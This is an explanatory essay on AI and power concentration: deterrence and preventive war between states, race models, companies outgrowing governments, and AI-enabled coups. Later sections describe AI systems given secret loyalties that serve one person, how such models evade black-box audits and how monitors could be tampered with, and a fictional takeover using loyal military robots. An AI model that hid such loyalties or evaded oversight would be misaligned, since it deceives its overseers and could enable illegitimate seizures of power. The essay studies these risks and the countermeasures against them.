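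The premise that the conflict would stay limited is the hardest to accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A developer could still guard its weights while leaving its data centre exposed, but many defences, such as better network security, protect against both thieves and saboteurs. Under this strategy, companies would need to be careful about improving security that they badly need against everyone else.

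Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The Iranian case shows that states do sabotage and attack dangerous projects in other countries. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them.

The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues more generally that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own, and that the uncertainty would encourage miscalculation. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the values given to winning, sabotage and war. In the example above, abandoning the project is stable if the chance of success is 1% but not if it is 10%. Since nobody knows the real chance, two governments could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

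Some critics accept the danger but prefer not to manage it with threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on being able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. States that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to attack that rival.

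### War by a state that expects to lose

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start one if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. This could happen even if the winner threatened nobody, because the loser would be reacting to what the winner might soon be able to do.

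Suppose a government values its independence at 100 and expects a war now to leave it with 40 on average. If it waits, it keeps the full 100 unless its rival gains complete dominance and leaves it with nothing. It would then prefer war if it thought the chance of that dominance was above 60%. If the rival has nuclear weapons and a war would leave the government with only 5, the chance would have to be above 95%. Nuclear weapons therefore make preventive war much less attractive, but a government that was certain its rival would gain complete dominance might still start one.

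Rendall and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. A strike might not eliminate the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

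War could also begin by mistake. Because AI is hard to measure, both sides might overestimate their strength and expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems. A state that feared its nuclear forces would be disabled before it could use them might hand launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, designed for use if a nuclear attack killed its leaders.

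Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its territory. A Chinese invasion or blockade could hurt the American AI industry even if China had other motives. *AI 2027* includes American contingency plans for strikes on data centres and chip factories. Leaders might consider such strikes once they believe AGI will decide which state dominates.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the factors that would push states towards a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that explaining AGI to leaders could help them prepare for it, but could also convince them that they must attack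 before it arrives.

### Games and models of the race

Abraham and colleagues built a mathematical model of two countries racing to AGI. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to continue at its usual pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Accelerating improves a country's chance of winning but makes the AGI riskier. The country that gets AGI first receives the larger reward, and the other benefits later by adopting the technology.

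With invented numbers, let the winner receive 10 and the loser 4. Countries moving at the same pace each have an even chance, a country that accelerates alone always wins, and an AGI built in haste costs both of them 2. One country's average result is then:

| Its choice | Rival keeps its usual pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 7 | 2 |
| Accelerate | 8 | 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and receive 5, although each would have received 7 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If haste lowers a country's payoff by 4 instead of 2, a country that accelerates alone gets only 6, so it does better to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it will still accelerate too. This matches the main result of Abraham and colleagues that cooperation becomes more stable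 when the risks outweigh the advantage of being first, but does not happen automatically.

The model is less suited to a winner that imposes its will on others, because it assumes that the loser always gains something. If losing meant domination and a score of −10, the harm from haste would have to exceed 10 before either country had a reason to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies the race as a series of games and finds that the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation to limit that spread. Both models treat each country as a single player with consistent aims, but governments seldom behave that way.

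Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a wargame in which about four teams spend four to five hours playing the United States, China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. The technology can develop very differently from one game to the next, so the game is better for practising decisions than for predicting the winner.

RAND has run a larger series of two-hour exercises, with 52 runs of nine scenarios by Girven's count. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of one scenario, "Two Moonshots". Players advised the US president after learning that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

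The players disagreed about how much danger the United States would be in if China were first. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while others, more worried about AI's threat to humanity, were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first mover would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether that advantage was real. The players advised only the American president, so the exercise is little evidence of how China's leaders would respond to the same news.

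## A company that becomes stronger than its government

A monopoly gives a company power over its customers, who have to accept its prices because nobody else sells the same thing. A monopolist may still have little political power, which is the ability to get its way against the government. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil at its peak, but in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that broke it into 34 companies.

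A company that built AGI well before its competitors would have a monopoly for as long as its lead lasted. To gain political power as well, it would have to make the government unable or unwilling to break it up, as the US government broke up Standard Oil.

### Depending on one company for protection

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes how a company could quickly become stronger than its government. Her premise is that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Developers already need AI to fix software flaws in time, and Cotra thinks people could come to need it against fraud, propaganda and armed drones too. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend on AI to defend them against other countries' AI.

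As long as several companies sell equally good systems, a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable today. But she thinks there is a good chance that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead would soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. Competitors' AI would then be too weak to defend against the leader's, so people might have to rely on the leader's AI to protect them from that same AI.

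The company could sell this AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to rely on it. Cotra thinks that if the AI had been trained to put the orders of the company's chief executive above the normal chain of command, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military.

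Building weapons in secret looks much harder, because the company would need factories in a country whose police can enter its buildings. If it sold its AI instead, the government would install the systems in its own weapons and offices. Officials could test them first, but Cotra worries that only the company's own AI would be good enough to do the testing.

Both versions also assume that AI research will accelerate itself and that the company can keep its AI under control, and neither seems to be true yet.

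Keeping several companies level with each other could prevent such a lead, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. They would also have to train their models to obey the law, not the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check compliance with both rules.

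Her rule about selling models would make it harder to build up a hidden lead, but it would also put dangerous models on sale as soon as a company's staff began using them. Under it, attackers could have bought Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released to only about 50 partners. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar suggests a safer version, in which companies share their best systems widely when that is safe and otherwise only with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors.

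Training AI to obey the law would be a good defence against a coup, but a weaker one against a company rich enough to get the law changed.

### Gaining power without breaking the law

Hadshar also describes a slower route, through wealth. Democratic governments look after their citizens partly out of self-interest, because healthy and contented people work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted. Elections might continue but have little influence, because the economy could change so much between them.

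A company that used AI in place of staff would also have fewer people to persuade. Employees can leak plans, refuse to carry them out or resign. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million.

In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The proposal is quietly dropped after the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese lead.

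In the story, Apex's systems subtly work for Apex. Hadshar notes that AI advice could favour the company that built it even if nobody intended it to, because the way a system is trained could skew its judgement. Officials who followed such advice would break no law and might never find out that it was biased.

Today's AI companies are far from funding most of a government's budget. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year. Even if the US government taxed away all of it, that would be little more than 1% of the more than $5 trillion the government collects each year. But Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45% in three months. If that rate continued, its annual revenue would pass $5 trillion in about three years. Growth that fast normally stops long before then, and it could continue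 only if AI took over a large part of the economy, as the scenario assumes.

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Other industries also spend money to shape the laws that affect them, which is a much smaller ambition than replacing the government.

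### The East India Company

The East India Company is the best-known case of a business that became a government. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and for a century and a half it was mainly a trading company with some fortified ports. In 1757, at Plassey, its commander Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was more than ten times as large. Clive won because he had conspired with local bankers and one of the ruler's generals, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops and then took the throne.

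In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land. By the early nineteenth century the Company had an army of roughly 200,000.

Much of this expansion resembles Cotra's argument about protection. Mir Jafar needed the Company's soldiers to stay in power. Other Indian rulers later paid for Company troops and gave up an independent foreign policy in return for protection. Because they relied on the Company for defence, they had little ability to resist it.

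In Britain the Company followed the slower route. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had been bribing politicians. Some of its employees came home rich enough to buy seats in Parliament. In 1783 the Company campaigned against a bill that would have put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. George III also opposed the bill, the House of Lords rejected it, and the government that proposed it fell.

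But the Company never became stronger than the British state. It depended on Parliament to renew its charter, and when it nearly went bankrupt in 1772 it had to ask for a loan. Parliament granted the loan in 1773 but imposed new rules on the Company. In 1784 Parliament gave a government board control over the Company's political affairs. The Company lost its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and after the rebellion of 1857 the Crown took over its territory and army.

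Parliament took 27 years after Plassey to establish that board, and the Crown took over only after 101 years. In the meantime, a famine in Bengal in 1769–70 killed a large part of the population, perhaps millions, while the Company went on collecting taxes. Bengalis had no vote in Parliament and little means of making it act sooner.

An American AI company might likewise remain under American control while dominating weaker countries that depended on it. The US government would have to react far faster than Parliament did, because an intelligence explosion might take only months.

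### Whether a government could stop it

The main objection to both routes is that a government can see a company growing too strong and then regulate, break up, seize or close it. The company's staff and data centres are within reach of the police. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation of AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

The government could still fail in several ways. The company might hide what its AI can do, or develop it too fast for officials to respond. The government might depend on the company too much to punish it, or the company might have captured the officials meant to control it. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government offers some evidence on all four.

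Anthropic had been supplying Claude to the Department of Defense. In contract talks, the department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

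Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin overturned one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the record behind the government's actions was "slim". But in September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

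The appeals court's reasoning matters for Cotra's argument. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the department feared loss of life if Claude refused during an operation. The majority held that the law applied even if Anthropic had no bad intentions, and the dissenting judge disagreed.

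A court has already accepted that an army takes a risk when it relies on AI that somebody else trains. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses. But Anthropic was using that control to limit what the government could do to its own citizens. A company able to refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help with legitimate defence, and people will disagree about whether the surveillance or the refusal to help with defence is the greater danger.

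The department depended on Claude for a while. It required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing a CNBC report, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

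But the department could find replacements. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. In November a senior official, Emil Michael, said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, the department would have had to accept its terms, do without the best AI or take it by force.

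Losing the government as a customer did Anthropic little visible harm. Its defence contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. It went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

The government had stronger powers, however. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the world's most capable models. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched them off for all its customers in response, and they stayed off until the department lifted the order on 30 June. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a government can control an AI company, and Anthropic did not try to defy the order.

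The courts were far slower. Anthropic sued in March, and in November it was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would rehear its case. The government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), though Morse thinks one is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). Very fast AI progress might therefore weaken the courts' control over companies and presidents well before it weakened a president's control over companies.

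Secrecy is harder to judge from these events, because the June order concerned models that Anthropic had already announced. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework for the government and companies to evaluate frontier models together, but taking part is voluntary. A company that wanted power could decline or submit a weaker model. Its employees might still report it, at least until AI had replaced most of them.

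Anthropic had clearly not captured the administration that blacklisted it. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and a government that punishes one laboratory and buys from another gives every laboratory a reason to seek its favour. An alliance between a company and a head of government could be more dangerous than a company acting alone. Hadshar warns that stricter government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

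Some people want to act before any company becomes stronger than its government. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned in September that companies able to control superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to ban superintelligence. At the end of 2026 the US government is clearly stronger than any AI company, so it could still pass such a law. It might not be able to enforce one against a company whose AI it couldn't match or replace.

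### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's founders worried about this danger in September 2017, when they were discussing whether to add a for-profit company to what was then a non-profit laboratory. In an email written also for Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a rival laboratory, might create one. Sutskever objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. He also asked Sam Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI related to his political goals. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the emails public.

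The following year OpenAI published a Charter, which commits it to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, so it could find a reason to keep competing.

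Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, restated the aim in April 2026. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) summarises his approach as giving everyone access to AI and resisting the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he did not mention competing providers as an alternative. Access alone gives users little power if one company can withdraw it. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, its customers could still use other providers.

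Some of OpenAI's other commitments have more legal force. When it restructured, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the terms. OpenAI's non-profit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. The non-profit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

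These protections have gaps. The non-profit's board can choose to give up its controlling shares, and the memorandum entitles the Attorney General to 21 days' notice of a change of control but gives him no explicit veto. It requires only two of the non-profit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the same people can largely run both. Stopping a release would also do little if the company kept its best model for itself. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, lists the promise to help a rival among those that survived, but not the non-profit's control of AGI once OpenAI has built it.

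The non-profit board had already tried to use its power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal right to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. If AI had been doing the staff's work, the outcome would have depended on whose orders the AI followed.

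Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect most of the board and whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left.

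This structure protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to put profit before safety. But it also prevents outside shareholders from restraining the founders, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that these shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. The structure would keep the founders in charge even if they later became less well-meaning.

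Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

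## How one leader could seize power with AI systems loyal to them

Political leaders depend on other people much as OpenAI's board depended on its staff in 2023. Dean Ball writes in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers and police use force for the ruler, officials run the government, and workers pay for it all through taxes. Ball, who runs a team at OpenAI but gives only his own views, thinks AI could end this dependence. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could replace most officials, and income from data centres could fund the state.

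Events in South Korea show how much this cooperation can matter. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The 190 legislators who had got into the building voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it partly credited the public's resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police. If the troops had been robots that obeyed only the president, they could have cleared the building.

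A country is also safer when a plot to seize power needs many people, because any of them could refuse and warn the public. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is only 8%. If the plot needs three people, the chance is 86%. Fifty copies of one AI model would not decide independently, because they would all have the same training. If one obeyed, the others probably would too.

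### Three risk factors

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, details how one person could use AI to take over a country. It concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. Nobody has built such AI. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI laboratories.

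More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought identifies three ways AI could weaken this protection.

AI systems might openly obey the head of an institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people will want AI in government to follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and they have legitimate authority over their institutions. In one of Forethought's examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because tension with a rival power is growing. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. The robots might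 then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, says a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who run, use or audit it. The simplest kind would wait for a specific signal and then take one fixed action. A more dangerous kind would look for opportunities in every task and choose its own methods.

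Forethought thinks a senior executive at a leading laboratory is most likely to create a secret loyalty. If AI did the laboratory's research, the executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. One of those successors might eventually control military robots. Even if the army inspected the robots thoroughly when it bought them, it could be too late, because the loyalty would have begun in the laboratory several generations earlier.

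The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could leave only a few laboratories at the frontier, a laboratory whose AI did its own research could get far ahead of the others, and a government could merge them all for security. Fewer people could also have access within a laboratory. The company might restrict dangerous abilities such as hacking to a few employees, and AI might replace the researchers who need access today. The chief executive could still demand unmonitored use. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain.

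These risk factors make one another worse. A chief executive with AI systems that do research and openly obey him can have them make other systems secretly loyal to him without any other person noticing. A president with the only superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and later whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup. A secretly loyal model could also hold back with everyone except one person, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities even if millions of people used it.

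### From a laboratory to a seizure of power

Forethought illustrates the argument with a fictional example. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into Project Prometheus, led by Nathan Reeves. After it builds an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which only he can use, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him.

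Outside organisations test the new systems but find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces install the systems in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves starts taking control because he distrusts what others would do with the technology. He apparently doesn't set out to become a dictator, so a background check meant to screen out people who want to rule the country might not have excluded him.

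Reeves's plan works only because the government leaves the project without a competitor, lets him replace the staff, and gives his AI systems control of much of the armed forces. Congress or the president could correct any of these mistakes while people still commanded most of the troops. But Reeves would not need the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

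Surrounding the White House would also not make courts, state governments and more than 300 million Americans obey the leader. Forethought replies that strikes and civil disobedience would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' work. That would require AI to run much of the economy as well as some of the army, so a coup attempted before then might succeed only in the capital.

A plotter with far better hacking tools than everyone else could also break into military robots and take control of them, especially if one laboratory's AI had designed most of them with the same flaws. An executive could also try to build weapons in secret, as in Cotra's scenario.

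A head of government could also build up power for a long time without robots. In another of Forethought's examples, a president uses AI to win elections by landslides, watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign state, takes emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. Each of the earlier steps makes the next one easier. The government already has some of the necessary legal powers, and AI would remove the staff shortage that keeps it from using them fully.

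*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes a more gradual route for an executive. It assumes that the head of a leading company wants power and will take it when he can, and it leaves readers to decide how doubtful that assumption is. A commenter on the LessWrong copy guessed, with low confidence, that subtle political manipulation by a loyal AI would multiply the odds of a dictatorship by ten at most, so odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise to no more than 1 to 100.

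Governments are starting to depend on AI, though they are far from having the robot armies in these stories. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Kwon and colleagues add that military personnel now use AI models on classified networks and that these models help choose targets. A secretly loyal model in such a role could mislead commanders but could not yet replace their soldiers.

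### An alliance between a head of government and a company

*New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* notes that people who worry about a deliberate power grab disagree about whether the main danger is the head of an AI lab or a head of state. The two could also work together. A president can command the armed forces, declare an emergency and protect the lab from prosecution, while the lab has the models, the chips and the staff who know how to change a model's behavior.

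The US government and the leading AI company can normally restrain each other, as the government and Anthropic did in 2026. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department a "warning shot" for how the risks of concentrated power will appear in future. If the president and the leading company wanted the same thing, neither would restrain the other.

An alliance between a president and an AI company could begin without a plan for a coup. The president might give contracts to the most cooperative company and hinder its competitors. The company might then supply a model that put the president's orders above everyone else's. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the government partly nationalises AI, and control passes to a small oversight committee where the chief executive has only one of several seats. The AI Futures Project considers it undesirable for even a committee to hold that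 much power.

The allies would have good reasons to distrust each other. The president would rely on AI that the company had trained and that might secretly serve its chief executive. Once the government had the model weights, the president could have the executive arrested. This distrust might prevent the alliance or encourage each partner to move against the other first, in which case the public would be no better off whoever won.

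### What experiments show about hidden loyalties

In July 2025, Grok 4, a publicly sold model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed behavior resembling a hidden loyalty. It consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. If it was unintended, it does not meet Kwon and colleagues' definition of a hidden loyalty. People outside the company noticed the behavior, but a model built to conceal its loyalty would be harder to catch.

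In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) altered three sizes of an open-weight model to create the first models with a secret loyalty and test ways of detecting it. In narrow circumstances, the altered models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to elicit it, and almost never when the conversation concerned a different politician.

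The auditors in this experiment could question the models but not look inside them. Using five standard questioning techniques, they found nothing when they did not know whom the model served, even if they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. When they knew the politician's name, their best result was 17% (five of 30 responses).

An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of its attempts. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of attempts before anyone altered it, so this result did not distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones. Reviewing the training data worked better than questioning the models. An AI reviewer picked out suspicious examples even when they were a small part of the data.

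*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours, using 56 models that each had one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country. The models generally did not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best extra tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped with some models but did less well overall.

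These averages probably overstate the chance of catching a coup plotter's AI. The investigator easily found behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery, but a loyalty that appears only in a political crisis gives auditors much less to notice. Every model in the set had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. But the investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might do better.

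The two experiments show that questioning a model is a poor way to find out who it is loyal to, but they don't show that anyone can build an AI that would plan a coup. Lamerton and Roger's models had a narrow loyalty and were much less capable than frontier models. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone else, but could gain them soon. That assessment may already be out of date, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026.

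### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

Forethought wants companies to train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone create a secret loyalty or get around a laboratory's security. Companies already publish rules for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A model that followed such rules could refuse an illegal order, as the South Korean commander did.

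But a plot may consist of steps that each look harmless. Lobbying is legal, and someone who finds a flaw in a computer system may want to repair it or attack it. Forethought therefore recommends that companies also keep records of how people use their models and look for suspicious patterns across many sessions.

In a constitutional crisis, a model might also have to decide what the law is. If it followed the private intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people would have too much power. If it always deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it relied on its own reading of the law, a clever lawyer might persuade it to accept a loophole. Forethought has no complete solution, but suggests testing models in advance on as many unlikely and controversial cases as possible.

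A leader might avoid the rules by using a version of the model without safeguards, which laboratories keep for research. Laboratories could require several people to approve each use of these versions, or stop making them, but researchers routinely retrain models, and retraining can produce a model that ignores the rules. A laboratory can also rewrite its own rules. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Anthropic's chief executive suggesting in February that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution. He added that he would not do this today because legislatures are too slow.

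Audits could reveal a loyalty that the model's rules were supposed to prevent, but they need much more access than the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment had, including access to the training data, the training code and the model's internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne think data checks, model tests, security and monitoring of deployed models are all seriously underdeveloped. A company's leader could also refuse access or choose friendly auditors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone who controls a model's training could tamper with the system that monitors it, so governments should get their testing tools from an independent source.

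Laboratories can make secret loyalties harder to create by dividing the work between teams and having several people review all the code. They can also keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal later changes but not a loyalty already present when the fingerprint was taken. These controls have to apply to the chief executive as well as ordinary employees.

Armies can protect themselves by buying AI from several suppliers, as the Defense Department already does, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI doesn't affect every weapon. But if those suppliers all used one laboratory's AI to design their products, they could all pass on the same loyalty. Dividing the contracts also doesn't make the army safe if part of it is enough for a coup, because one disloyal company among three equal suppliers would still control a third of the robots.

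Using several AI suppliers would also do little to stop a president who had lawful command over all their systems. Forethought suggests giving different officers control of different groups of robots, or requiring several people to approve important orders. It also considers a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. Governments may resist these limits because they could slow the army in a war, when a leader could also most easily demand wider powers.

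Giving more people access to the best AI reduces the danger that one leader will use it to seize power. Forethought proposes giving the public access to most systems that are good at strategy, letting employees and auditors use the ones that do AI research, and giving hacking tools first to people who defend important systems. It would restrict military capabilities and have several government bodies supervise them. Wider access to hacking tools would increase the danger from small malicious groups, so how many people should have access depends on the capability.

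Sharing a model also does not give others the computers to run it. If a president could run a million copies and the opposition only a thousand, the president would have far more help from the same model.

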